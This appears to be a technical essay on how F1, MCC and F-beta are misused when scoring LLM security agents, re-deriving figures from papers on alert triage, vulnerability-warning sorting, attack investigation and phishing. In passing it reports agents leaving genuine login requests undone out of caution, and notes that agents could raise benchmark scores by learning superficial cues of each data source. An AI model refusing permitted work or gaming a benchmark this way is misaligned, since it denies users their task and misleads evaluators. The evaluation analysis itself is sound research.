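As the prevalence approaches zero, the F1 threshold grows without limit and the share of positives found falls to zero, while the MCC threshold levels off. Solving Holzmann and Klar's equation for this example gives a limit of about 110, at which the classifier still finds 9% of positives. Holzmann and Klar found a similar steep rise in the thresholds when they replaced the bell curves with heavy-tailed or skewed distributions, but they do not prove this for every distribution.

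Holzmann and Klar regard this as a failure of both scores. Whether they are right depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is as bad as 10 false alarms and 0.01% of cases are positive, the threshold that minimises expected cost is about 1,000. This is much stricter than the F1 threshold of 215 and would find even fewer positives. Their complaint is stronger when the evaluator chose how many negatives to collect, because the rarity of positives in the test set is then no evidence of their rarity in use, but it still raises the threshold.

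Their remedy is to add a constant to each score. The modified MCC is

(TPR − FPR) × √[(d + π(1 − π)) / (d + q(1 − q))]

In the ordinary MCC, q(1 − q) comes close to zero when a classifier rarely answers "yes", which raises the score. The constant d limits this effect. With d = 0 the formula is the ordinary MCC, and as d grows it approaches TPR − FPR. If positives are at most half of the cases, the best threshold can never exceed (1 + 2d)/(2d), which is 6 for d = 0.1. A similar constant d₀ in the denominator of F1 gives

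(d₀ + 2π) × TPR / (d₀ + π + q)

and keeps the threshold at or below 1/d₀.

In the simulation where the best MCC threshold found only 32% of positives at a prevalence of 1%, the best threshold for the modified MCC with d = 0.1 found 70%. The false positive rate also rose from 0.6% to 7.1%, so precision fell from about 35% to 9%. Holzmann and Klar then used records of 150,000 borrowers, 6.7% of whom had fallen seriously behind on payments, and removed enough of these late payers to lower their share to 1.4%. With gradient boosting, a method that combines many small decision trees, the best MCC threshold found 48% of late payers before the removal and 12% after. The best threshold for the modified MCC found 65% before and 55% after, but its false positive rate after the removal was 7.2%, compared with 0.7% for the standard MCC.

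Choosing d also means deciding how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, but in units that are hard to interpret. A threshold of at most 6 implies that a miss is at least 16 times as bad as a false alarm at a prevalence of 1%, and at least 1,666 times as bad at 0.01%. An evaluator who accepts those ratios could use them directly to calculate the expected cost.

### F-beta and the choice of beta

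F-beta is the weighted version of F1:

F-beta = (1 + β²) × TP / [(1 + β²) × TP + β² × FN + FP]

F-beta with β = 1 is F1. A larger β gives more weight to recall, because each false negative counts β² times as much as a false positive. Ferrer shows that 1 − F-beta equals the number of errors, weighted in this way, divided by the sum of β² times the number of actual positives and the number of "yes" answers.

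That divisor differs between systems, so setting β² to the true cost ratio can still rank them wrongly. If a miss costs as much as two false alarms, A's errors cost the equivalent of 30 false alarms and B's cost 42. A is therefore better, but with β² = 2 its F-beta is 0.50 and B's is 0.56. B scores higher whenever β² exceeds 1.25, but its errors cost less than A's only if a miss costs more than 3.5 false alarms.

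Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026), in *SIR-Bench*, chose β = 3, which weights recall nine times as heavily as precision. Their benchmark, built at Amazon Web Services, has 794 simulated cloud incidents, of which 475 are real attacks and 319 are false alerts. An agent investigates each one and decides which it is. They give two reasons for their choice:

- A missed attack lets the intruder keep access and steal data, while a false alarm only wastes an analyst's time.
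- An agent that raises a false alarm has typically seen ambiguous signs and been cautious, while one that dismisses a real attack has more likely hallucinated or reasoned superficially.

The first reason supports a β above 1 but does not explain why the weight should be nine rather than four or a hundred. The second is a claim about why agents err, and Begimher and colleagues do not report how often either kind of error had the cause they suggest.

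Their score also differs from the usual F-beta. In place of precision they use the share of false alerts that the agent correctly dismisses, which is 1 − FPR. The agent detected 97.1% of the attacks and dismissed 73.4% of the false alerts, for a score of 0.942. (The formula as printed swaps the two rates in the denominator and would give 0.75, but the usual order gives 0.94.)

The substitution stops an agent from scoring well by calling every alert an attack. Such an agent would get an ordinary F-beta of 0.937 on this benchmark, close to the tested agent's 0.956, but a modified score of 0. However, the modified score stays the same at every prevalence, so it hides low precision when attacks are rare. If only 2% of alerts were real attacks, the tested agent's precision would be about 7% and its ordinary F-beta 0.42, while its modified score would still be 0.94.

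### Missed attacks behind a good F1

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, tested five common ways of organising an agent's work on 1,247 security alerts, 225 of them from an attack. The agents, all running on GPT-4.1, could search the surrounding logs before dismissing an alert or passing it to an analyst. The agent with the best F1, 0.744, made a few searches and then answered in a single pass. It dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts. Self-consistency, which takes the majority answer of three runs, sent analysts only 8.5% of all alerts but dismissed 54.2% of those from the attack.

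The published rates imply that the single-pass agent missed 91 attack alerts and raised one false alarm. A judge that missed 7 and raised 143 false alarms would have the same F1 of 0.744. It would be the better choice if a miss were more than 1.7 times as harmful as a false alarm, but its MCC would be lower, at 0.70 against the agent's 0.74.

The investigation records partly support Begimher and colleagues' second reason. In 211 of the 602 missed attacks across the five methods, no search had returned any records, and the agents often treated the empty result as grounds for dismissal. But not all false alarms came from caution over new signs. One method had the agent review its own decision, which raised its false alarms from 8 to 65. In 74 of the 95 cases where the review changed the answer, the agent had retrieved no new record.

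Tsegai and colleagues then built their own system, AIDA, in which one agent proposes a decision, a second challenges it and a third decides. The system is instructed to treat a missed attack as substantially worse than passing on a harmless alert. AIDA reached an F1 of 0.958, missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent analysts 18.4% of all alerts. The first agent working alone reached an F1 of 0.917 on a subset of 300 alerts, so the instructions, rather than the debate between agents, may account for much of the gain.

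The harmless alerts in this test were also easy to tell from the attacks. Two detection rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A script that labelled every alert from those two rules an attack and dismissed the rest would have an F1 of 0.989, higher than AIDA's. The script's precision would be lower on a network where ordinary visitors also trigger these rules.

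On these alerts, AIDA catches 84 more attacks than the single-pass agent and raises 11 more false alarms, so it is the better choice unless a miss is much less harmful than a false alarm. If both systems kept the same error rates but only 2% of alerts came from attacks, AIDA would be better when a miss was more than 1.4 times as harmful as a false alarm. At 0.01%, a miss would have to be about 290 times as harmful, though this estimate is rough because it relies on the single-pass agent's one false alarm.

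## What published evaluations of security agents report

Published evaluations of security agents rarely include all the numbers needed to check a score, but a reader can often work out the missing ones. Fumero and colleagues report accuracy, F1 and the MCC for their agent, CyberSleuth, but not the counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. Each version of the agent gave only 60 answers, so usually only one confusion matrix fits all three scores.

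### CyberSleuth on twenty staged attacks

Fumero and colleagues designed CyberSleuth using 20 incidents. The attack succeeded in 14 of them and failed in the other 6 because the service had been patched or the vulnerable component was switched off. Three runs per incident give 42 answers about successful attacks (the positive class) and 18 about failed ones.

They first compared three ways of organising the agent, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o and limited to 25 steps:

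- The Single Agent sees a one-line summary of every packet and opens the packets that look interesting.
- The Tshark Expert Agent sees a list of connections and asks a second agent, in plain English, to examine them with the packet-analysis program tshark.
- The Flow Reporter Agent has a second agent go through the connections first and write a report. The main agent works from that report and can search the web, but it cannot go back to the traffic.

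The last row of the table is added for comparison.

| System | Right vulnerability named | Accuracy on attack success | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single Agent | 28% | 0.47 | 0.49 | −0.11 |
| Tshark Expert Agent | 35% | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Flow Reporter Agent | 45% | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| Always "succeeded" | – | 0.70 | 0.82 | undefined |

All three systems have lower accuracy and a lower F1 than a judge that calls every attack a success, but the Flow Reporter Agent's MCC of 0.45 indicates that its judgements are still useful. Its scores fit 19 true positives, 23 false negatives, no false positives and 18 true negatives. On those counts, the agent missed more than half of the successful attacks but never mistook a failure for a success. An analyst could therefore have relied on every "yes" it gave, whereas a "yes" from the constant judge carries no information.

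The Single Agent has the higher F1 (0.49 against 0.46), but the Tshark Expert Agent has the higher MCC (0.00 against −0.11). Neither ranking means much, because both systems perform close to chance, where F1 depends heavily on how often a system answers "yes". No set of 60 yes-or-no answers exactly reproduces the printed accuracy and MCC of either system. Some of their runs may have ended without a verdict. That would also explain why Fumero and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.13 for an older baseline agent, far below what guessing would give.

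### Why the Single Agent's MCC was negative

Fumero and colleagues attribute the Single Agent's negative MCC to its tendency to answer "unsuccessful" when it has not found enough evidence. Since most of the attacks succeeded, this tendency makes it more likely to choose the wrong class.

The habit of answering "no" explains the low accuracy but not the negative MCC. An agent that answered "no" at random two-thirds of the time would have an expected accuracy of 0.43, an F1 of about 0.45 and an MCC of around 0. The MCC falls below zero only if the agent answers "yes" to a larger share of the failed attacks than of the successful ones. This might happen because successful attacks leave longer traces in which the evidence is harder to find, but the published scores are not given separately for successful and failed attacks.

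Chance is a simpler explanation for the MCC of −0.11. The MCC of 60 independent random answers has a standard deviation of 0.13, so this result is no evidence that the agent did worse than guessing. The Flow Reporter Agent also answers "no" too readily, yet its MCC is well above zero. According to the reconstructed counts, it answered "no" 41 times out of 60 and was wrong 23 times.

Fumero and colleagues also describe the Single Agent's accuracy and F1 as reasonable, although its accuracy of 47% is below both the 50% they give for a random guess and the 70% reached by always answering "yes".

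### Two kinds of F1 in one table

Fumero and colleagues then kept the Flow Reporter design and changed the language model. The counts below are reconstructed from the printed accuracy and MCC, assuming that every run gave a verdict and that the scores were computed on all 60 answers pooled. The two F1 columns after the printed one are calculated from those counts.

| Model | TP | FN | FP | TN | Printed F1 | F1, "succeeded" | Macro F1 | MCC |
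|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 30 | 12 | 0 | 18 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 | 29 | 13 | 0 | 18 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 32 | 10 | 3 | 15 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Kimi K2 | 32 | 10 | 3 | 15 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 19 | 23 | 0 | 18 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 20 | 22 | 2 | 16 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Always "succeeded" | 42 | 0 | 18 | 0 | – | 0.82 | 0.41 | undefined |

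The table seems to mix two kinds of F1, both described only as "F1 score". The printed scores for the four best models are consistent with macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, but not with F1 for the "succeeded" class. Llama's score is consistent only with F1 for the "succeeded" class, and GPT-4o's is consistent with either.

o3's macro F1 of 0.79 is well above the constant judge's 0.41. A reader who mistook the 0.79 for positive-class F1 would compare it with the constant judge's 0.82 and wrongly conclude that the best model does worse than the constant judge. With positive-class F1 throughout, o3, DeepSeek and Kimi would lead the constant judge by about 0.01, and GPT-5 would fall just short of it. An F1 score therefore cannot be compared even with the simplest baseline unless the reader knows which kind of F1 it is.

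The ranking also depends on which F1 is used. GPT-5 is ahead of DeepSeek on macro F1 and the MCC, but behind it on positive-class F1. DeepSeek found three more successful attacks and raised three more false alarms, so it is the better choice whenever a missed attack is worse than a false alarm, as is likely in an investigation after an attack. However, the three answers could all come from a single incident, which is too little evidence for choosing a model.

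These scores don't cover the rest of the agent's report. In its 60 runs, o3 judged the outcome correctly 48 times but named the right vulnerability only about 29 times. So in at least about 19 runs, it gave the correct yes or no without naming the right vulnerability.

### How much one label or one answer matters

The 20 design incidents come from an earlier benchmark, *CFA-Bench*, in which De Santis, Huang and colleagues (2025) counted 15 successful attacks and 5 failures. Fumero and colleagues count 14 and 6 because they list an attack on version 2.4.50 of the Apache web server as failed, while the earlier paper lists it as successful.

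This label affects three of the 60 answers. GPT-4o's reconstructed counts contain no false positives, so the model must have answered "no" in all three runs on that incident. If the earlier label is right, those three true negatives become false negatives, and the model's F1 drops from 0.62 to 0.59 and its MCC from 0.45 to 0.39.

In a second, even smaller test, Fumero and colleagues checked the agent on attacks that could not have appeared in the models' training data. They staged 10 incidents with vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025. Five attacks succeeded and five failed. Both o3 and GPT-5 had an accuracy of 0.90, an F1 of 0.90 and an MCC of 0.82. DeepSeek R1 had an accuracy of 0.70, an F1 of 0.73 and an MCC of 0.41.

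DeepSeek's scores fit 4 true positives, 1 false negative, 2 false positives and 3 true negatives, with F1 calculated for the "succeeded" class. Those counts would give a macro F1 of 0.70. The reported F1 of 0.90 for o3 and GPT-5 fits only macro F1, since one error in ten answers gives a positive-class F1 of either 0.89 or 0.91. This table also seems to mix positive-class and macro F1.

The next table shows what happens to DeepSeek's scores if one answer changes.

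| DeepSeek R1 on the 2025 incidents | TP | FN | FP | TN | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As reconstructed | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| One false alarm corrected | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| The miss corrected | 5 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0.83 | 0.65 |

Correcting one false alarm would raise DeepSeek's MCC by 0.19, almost half of the gap to the leaders. Fumero and colleagues take its MCC of 0.41 as a sign that it was closer to guessing. Coin flips would get at least seven of ten answers right 17% of the time, so the score is compatible with guessing, but it is equally compatible with a fairly good model that was unlucky on two incidents.

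The researchers also gave CyberSleuth 10 recordings of ordinary web browsing. It reported no malicious activity except two possible attempts to guess a password, and in those two sessions the researchers had typed wrong passwords on purpose. The scores do not include these recordings. Counting them as ten more correct negatives would have raised the MCC from 0.82 to 0.87 or 0.88, depending on whether the one error was a miss or a false alarm, but would not have changed positive-class F1.

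### SastBench: real flaws among false warnings

*SASTBENCH* (Feiglin and Dar, 2026) tests whether agents can sort the warnings of a static analyser. Only 299 of its 2,737 cases are positives. These are real flaws from a public vulnerability database, reported after February 2025 so that the tested models could not have learned about them. The 2,438 negatives are warnings from the analyser Semgrep on the same projects. Feiglin and Dar removed warnings close to a known flaw and assumed that most of the rest were false, without checking each one by hand.

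The resulting prevalence of 10.9% is realistic. In one industry report that Feiglin and Dar cite, 91% of 2,166 warnings were noise.

An agent receives the whole code repository, can read files and search for symbols, and must answer "true positive" or "false positive". Feiglin and Dar ran each agent only once because of the cost. They used the MCC as their main score and also reported F1. The table shows seven of their twelve agents and a baseline that always gives the same answer.

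| Agent | Precision | Recall | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, improved prompt | 0.169 | 0.582 | 0.262 | 0.148 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, improved prompt | 0.140 | 0.722 | 0.235 | 0.110 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mini SWE-Agent | 0.100 | 0.869 | 0.180 | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, simple prompt | 0.140 | 0.565 | 0.224 | 0.084 |
| DeepSeek R1, simple prompt | 0.123 | 0.544 | 0.201 | 0.042 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, simple prompt | 0.112 | 0.480 | 0.182 | 0.007 |
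| Llama 4 Maverick, simple prompt | 0.100 | 0.235 | 0.140 | −0.020 |
| Always "real flaw" | 0.109 | 1.000 | 0.197 | undefined |

Gemini 2.5 Flash's MCC of 0.007 shows that it does no better than chance. Its F1 of 0.182 does not show this by itself, because a weak detector that finds half of the flaws and raises many false alarms could score the same. To reach the same conclusion from F1, a reader has to know the prevalence and work out that flagging everything scores 0.197, or that random flagging at the model's own rate scores about 0.18. For a test set of this size, the MCC of random answers has a standard deviation of 0.02, so Llama's −0.020 is also indistinguishable from guessing.

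Even the best agent is of limited use. Given its rates, it would pass about 1,030 of the 2,737 cases to a developer, including 174 real flaws, and discard the other 125 flaws. A random selection of the same size would contain about 112 flaws.

Feiglin and Dar found that F1 and the MCC "produce almost the same model rankings". Eleven of the twelve agents are in the same order by both metrics. The exception is Mini SWE-Agent, a general programming agent, which ranks fourth by the MCC and tenth by F1.

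That exception is probably not a real disagreement. The agent's precision of 0.100 is below the prevalence of 0.109, so its MCC should be negative, but the printed value is +0.092. Its precision and recall would also give an accuracy of 0.13 on the full set, but the printed accuracy is 0.327. All its scores fit a set with about 8.5% positives, so the agent may have been scored on only part of the benchmark. With the same true and false positive rates on the full set, its F1 would be about 0.22 and its MCC about 0.10, which would rank it third by MCC and about level with fourth place by F1.

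#### A recall score that rewards precision

Feiglin and Dar also report F2, the version of F-beta that gives recall more weight, because missing a real flaw usually does more harm than checking a false alarm. Their formula is correct, but the printed values match F0.5, which gives precision more weight. For the leading Gemini agent, the printed F2 is 0.197, but the agent's precision and recall give an F2 of 0.391 and an F0.5 of 0.197.

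Correcting the F2 error moves Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the improved prompt into first place, with a score of 0.394. Flagging every warning scores 0.380, higher than all but two of the agents. If a missed flaw is as serious as F2 assumes, most of the agents are no better than reading every warning.

#### Better scores without reading the project

The positives and negatives come from different sources, so a program might tell them apart by superficial signs. To check this, Feiglin and Dar trained five simple classifiers on numerical summaries of the entries, without access to the repositories. They tested the classifiers on 603 cases from projects excluded from the training data. The best, a small neural network, had 30 true positives, 61 false positives, 47 false negatives and 465 true negatives. Its F1 was 0.36 and its MCC was 0.26.

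All five classifiers had a higher MCC than the best agent's 0.148, although Feiglin and Dar conclude that shortcuts bring only limited success. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, which had no labelled examples to learn from, and the share of positives was slightly higher in the smaller set. Still, the result means that an agent could roughly double its score on this benchmark by learning what an entry from each source looks like. Neither F1 nor the MCC distinguishes that kind of success from an understanding of the code.

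### When "false alarm" is the positive class

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Deshapriya, Licorish and colleagues (2026) tested three language models on a second set of warnings, which came from the analysers PMD and SonarQube and which they had labelled by hand. They made the opposite choice of positive class, counting a false warning as a positive, so a false positive is a genuine warning that the model wrongly dismisses.

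Deshapriya and colleagues use the MCC for overall performance, F1 for removing as many false warnings as possible, and balanced accuracy for keeping as many genuine ones as possible. Choosing a score by purpose is sensible, but F1 does not quite match theirs. They write that dismissing a genuine warning is worse than leaving a false one in the list, but F1 weights the two errors equally. F0.5 would have been closer to their aim.

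How Deshapriya and colleagues built the test sets also had a large effect on F1. They removed all warnings from rules that had produced no false warnings in the samples, and most of the analysers' rules fell into this group. The last three columns of the table are calculated from their published figures.

| Test set | False warnings before removal | After removal | F1 of always "false" | Accuracy of the better constant answer | Accuracy of the three models |
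|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMD, Stack Overflow code | 18.5% | 70.5% | 0.83 | 70.5% | 89.2–95.0% |
| PMD, Apache Tomcat | 13.4% | 61.5% | 0.76 | 61.5% | 60.7–67.5% |
| SonarQube, Stack Overflow code | 4.6% | 20.0% | 0.33 | 80.0% | 88.0–89.3% |
| SonarQube, Apache Tomcat | 7.0% | 14.8% | 0.26 | 85.2% | 83.2–90.9% |

In the first set, the removal raised F1 from 0.31 to 0.83 for dismissing every warning. The best model's F1 ranged from 0.52 to 0.96 across the four sets, and Deshapriya and colleagues conclude that performance depends on the dataset's characteristics. Prevalence alone must account for some of that range, since the F1 of a constant answer varies from 0.26 to 0.83.

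Comparing each model's accuracy with that of a constant answer separates the sets more clearly. On the first set, all three models did much better than a constant answer. On the second, the best model was only six points more accurate than dismissing everything, and the weakest was slightly less accurate than dismissing everything.

Deshapriya and colleagues apply the same caution to other researchers' results. An earlier system had reached an F1 of 0.99 on Juliet, a public collection of artificial flaws. About 85% of the warnings in that test were genuine, so calling all of them genuine would have given an F1 of 0.92.

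### Very rare positives in system logs

Prevalence is far lower when a system must find the malicious files and processes in a computer's logs. *From Alerts to Intelligence* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents SHIELD, which narrows the logs to suspicious periods and then has a language model investigate them. One of its test sets, CADETS, comes from an exercise by the American defence research agency DARPA and contains 47 malicious items among more than 812,000.

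Sun and colleagues report all four counts, so the scores can be checked. The F1 column and the last column below are recomputed.

| System on CADETS | TP | FP | FN | F1 | Printed MCC | Recomputed MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHIELD | 15 | 0 | 32 | 0.484 | 0.546 | 0.565 |
| ORTHRUS | 16 | 15 | 31 | 0.410 | 0.419 | 0.419 |
| Flash | 43 | 17,272 | 4 | 0.005 | 0.045 | 0.047 |
| MAGIC | 46 | 79,801 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.071 | 0.022 |

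The MCC printed for MAGIC is about three times the value its counts give. This error puts MAGIC ahead of Flash on MCC, even though MAGIC raises more than four times as many false alarms. With the corrected value, F1 and MCC rank the four systems in the same order. Because there are so few positives, MCC is almost exactly the geometric mean of precision and recall, so the extra information from 800,000 true negatives hardly affects it.

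Sun and colleagues emphasise SHIELD's precision, which is perfect here, but SHIELD misses 32 of the 47 malicious items, while Flash misses 4. SHIELD still scores far higher on both F1 and the Matthews correlation coefficient. This is reasonable, since nobody could inspect Flash's 17,272 false alarms to find 43 malicious items.

The choice is harder on a set of logs from a Windows 10 machine. SHIELD found 29 of 136 malicious items with 42 false alarms, while an older system, NodLink, found 91 with 560 false alarms. SHIELD scores higher on both F1 (0.28 against 0.23) and the MCC (0.27 against 0.22), but NodLink would be preferable if a missed item were more than 8.4 times as harmful as a false alarm.

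The definition of a malicious item affected the results at least as much as the choice of score. The Flash and MAGIC papers reported high precision by counting everything within two steps of a known malicious item as malicious too. When Sun and colleagues counted only the items named in the official attack reports, the precision of both systems fell to about 1% or less.

#### A suspicious run of negative scores

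On another dataset, ATLASv2, Sun and colleagues compared SHIELD with AirTag, a detector built on an older language model. AirTag's MCC was negative on all ten subsets, at −0.26 on the first. The team attributes AirTag's poor results to background noise from real human activity.

Another possibility is that SHIELD's and AirTag's rows treat opposite classes as positive. In the first subset, SHIELD's row has 921 positives and 1,441 negatives, while AirTag's has 1,441 and 921. The counts are also swapped in the other nine subsets.

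Swapping both the correct labels and AirTag's answers would leave the MCC unchanged. Swapping only the correct labels would reverse the sign of every MCC. In that case, AirTag's MCC on the first subset should be +0.26, and its F1 should be 0.39 instead of 0.13. The published counts do not show which of the two happened. But ten negative values in a row are a good reason to check the coding, because a detector that is consistently worse than chance is detecting a real pattern but giving the opposite answers.

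### Counting an attack once and a false alarm many times

The way an evaluation counts cases can also make its confusion matrix lopsided. For example, the alert-triage task in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* counts each attack scenario once but counts every flagged chunk of a harmless scenario separately. The task has ten attack scenarios, and the benchmark as a whole has fifteen harmless ones.

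Suppose a model recognises all ten attacks but also raises the alarm in three harmless scenarios, flagging five chunks in each. Counted by scenario, it has 3 false positives and an F1 of 0.87. The benchmark counts every flagged chunk, so the model has 15 false positives and an F1 of 0.57. This rule heavily penalises a common error, since the five models tested tended to report a wide range of harmless activity as attacks.

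If every log chunk without an alert in a harmless scenario counted as a true negative, the MCC would also depend on how finely the logs were split. Counting whole scenarios, both harmful and harmless, avoids this problem for both MCC and F1.

### When the answer is an action

Some agents never state a verdict, so the evaluator has to infer it from what they do. In *CREDLEAKBENCH*, Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues (2026) gave agents the passwords and personal data of an invented user and showed them fake and genuine login pages. Phishing is the positive class, so withholding the data from a phishing page is a true positive and leaking it is a false negative. Submitting nothing to a genuine page is a false positive, whether the agent refused or did not finish.

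In one setting, the agent looks through an inbox without being asked to log in anywhere. Half of the 256 cases involve phishing. Ahmed and colleagues report the MCC, averaged over three runs, but no F1, so the F1 column below is calculated from their average rates.

| Agent, inbox setting | Leaks on phishing | Inaction on genuine requests | F1, "phishing" | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.8% | 63.8% | 0.750 | 0.439 |
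| GPT-5-mini | 14.1% | 43.8% | 0.748 | 0.442 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9.4% | 54.7% | 0.739 | 0.403 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.8% | 88.3% | 0.686 | 0.197 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 20.3% | 59.4% | 0.667 | 0.221 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.1% | 44.3% | 0.587 | 0.156 |
| Never submits anything | 0% | 100% | 0.667 | undefined |

Opus 4.8 has a higher F1 than GPT-5.6-luna but a lower MCC. Opus hardly ever leaks, but it also leaves 88% of the genuine requests undone, so it behaves much like an agent that does nothing. Such an agent would have an F1 of 0.667 here, the same as GPT-5.6-luna. If "genuine" were the positive class, GPT-5.6-luna would have a clearly higher F1 than Opus, 0.50 compared with 0.21.

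The best agent depends on how much damage a leaked password would do. For a user who most wants to avoid leaks, Sonnet is the best choice because it and Opus leak passwords least often, and Sonnet completes more of the genuine requests.

The two scores also rank the models differently in the other setting, where the user sends a link and asks the agent to log in. Opus leaked in 31.2% of the phishing cases and failed to act on 6.6% of the genuine ones. Gemini leaked in 40.6% and failed to act on only 0.1%. Opus therefore has the higher F1 (0.78 to 0.74), while Gemini has the slightly higher MCC (0.648 to 0.641).

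These results depend on the mix of tricks that Ahmed and colleagues used. They divided the phishing cases equally among eight kinds, such as misspelled addresses and certificate warnings. In one kind, the address is correct but the connection is unencrypted, and Opus leaked in 90.6% of these cases. Without them, its leak rate would be 23% instead of 31%, and its MCC would be 0.72 instead of 0.64.

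A two-by-two table also doesn't show whether the agent completed the user's task. In a further test, the phishing message concerned a real task, such as a bill, that the agent could have completed through the genuine site. Opus leaked nothing in the 672 cases where this was possible, but it never completed the login at the genuine site. GPT-5-mini completed that login in 27.7% of cases and leaked data in 10.4%. If the agents were scored only on whether they withheld the data from the phishing page, Opus would have perfect recall and GPT-5-mini would not. Ahmed and colleagues therefore report three outcomes for this test: the agent reached the genuine site safely, leaked data, or did neither.

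## Scoring an agent that is run several times

Fumero and colleagues ran CyberSleuth three times on every incident, while Feiglin and Dar ran each agent on SastBench only once. An agent that judges the same incidents three times produces three confusion matrices, which evaluators can combine in several ways, including averaging the runs' scores or adding up their counts and computing one score. These two methods give the same accuracy but usually different values of F1 and the MCC, and the difference can be larger than the gap between two competing agents.

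### A single answer, a majority vote or any alarm

The score should describe the agent as it will be used. If a security team runs the agent once per incident and acts on its answer, the score should reflect the quality of a typical run. The team might instead run the agent three times and take the majority answer, or investigate whenever at least one run returns "yes".

Suppose the runs are independent and the agent answers "yes" to a given incident with probability p. Over three runs, it answers "yes" in a majority with probability 3p² − 2p³ and in at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)³.

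| "Yes" in a single run | "Yes" by majority of three | "Yes" in at least one of three |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 89.6% | 99.2% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 65.7% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 27.1% |

A majority vote over several runs makes the agent's more common answer even more common. It removes most false alarms that occur in only 10% of runs, but it also loses attacks that the agent recognises in only 30% of runs. Voting therefore cannot correct an agent that usually misses a certain kind of attack, and the three-run vote that Tsegai and colleagues tested still dismissed more than half of the attack alerts. Acting on a "yes" from any run catches more of these attacks but also raises more false alarms.

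Coding benchmarks have similar measures, pass@k (at least one of k attempts succeeds) and pass^k (all k succeed). In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of programming tasks in a single attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% in all five. These measures count correct solutions, whereas an alarm rule counts "yes" answers. A rule that acts on any "yes" finds an attack if at least one run is right, but it dismisses a harmless event only if every run is right. Its recall is therefore pass@k on the positives, and its false positive rate is one minus pass^k on the negatives. Using pass@k for both classes would overstate the skill of a judge that guesses, since at least one of five coin tosses is right 97% of the time.

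An evaluator with more than three runs can estimate how a three-run rule would perform without picking three of them arbitrarily. If an incident got "yes" in c of m runs, a random choice of k runs contains at least one "yes" with probability

1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. An attack flagged in 4 of 10 runs would trigger the any-"yes" rule for 83% of the possible sets of three runs. Counting the sets with at least two "yes" answers in the same way shows that a majority vote would catch it for only 33%.

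### Three runs on 20 incidents

Suppose an agent is run three times on a test set of 20 incidents, 2 of which are successful attacks. In the first run, it finds both attacks and raises two false alarms. In the second, it finds one of the attacks, and in the third, it answers "no" every time.

| | TP | FN | FP | TN | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
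| Run 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 18 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Run 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 18 | 0 | undefined |
| Mean of the three scores | – | – | – | – | 0.44 | 0.45 or 0.68 |
| Pooled counts | 3 | 3 | 2 | 52 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Majority vote | 1 | 1 | 0 | 18 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Any "yes" | 2 | 0 | 2 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The same 60 answers give an F1 of 0.44, 0.55 or 0.67, depending on how the evaluator combines the runs. The mean MCC is 0.45 if the evaluator counts the run with an undefined MCC as 0, and 0.68 if the evaluator drops it. Dropping it raises the score by excluding the agent's worst run, in which it missed both attacks.

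Accuracy has no such problem. It is 90%, 95% and 90% in the three runs, which averages 91.7%, and the pooled accuracy is 55/60, also 91.7%. Averaging works because every run has the same denominator, 20. The denominator of F1, 2TP + FP + FN, is 6 in the first run, 3 in the second and 2 in the third. Pooled F1 is the average of the three scores weighted by these denominators:

(6 × 0.67 + 3 × 0.67 + 2 × 0) / 11 = 0.55

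Every "yes" adds to this denominator, so pooling gives more weight to runs that answer "yes" often. The run that found nothing has a weight of 1/3 in the plain mean but only 2/11 in the pooled score.

The pooled MCC of 0.50 is lower than the MCC of either run that has one. It too is a weighted sum of the runs' scores. If q is a run's share of "yes" answers and q̄ is the average share over k runs, the run's weight is

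√[q(1 − q)] / (k × √[q̄(1 − q̄)])

The weights here are 0.48, 0.26 and 0. They add up to 0.75, and would add up to 1 only if the agent answered "yes" equally often in every run. Pooling therefore lowers the MCC of an agent that answers "yes" more often in some runs than in others. Pooling can also include the third run, because its four counts are defined even though its MCC is not.

Pooled counts are the better guide if the agent will judge many incidents once each. Over thousands of incidents, hits and errors accumulate in proportion to their average rates, so the F1 approaches that of the pooled counts. The mean F1 estimates the score to expect from one run on a test set of this size. An agent with the example's average rates (a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 3.7%) and independent errors has an expected F1 of 0.50 on 20 incidents with 2 attacks, but would score 0.55 on a very large set with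 the same prevalence.

If the team will use a vote, the evaluator should score the vote itself. But three runs give only one vote per incident, so the evaluator cannot measure how much a second vote would differ from the first.

### The bias of an averaged F1

Researchers encountered the averaging problem earlier in cross-validation, which splits a dataset into parts called folds and tests a classifier on each fold after training it on the others. Forman and Scholz, in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, found that papers and software packages combined the folds' F1 scores in different ways, usually without specifying the method. Some averaged the F1 scores, some took the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall, and some calculated F1 from the pooled counts.

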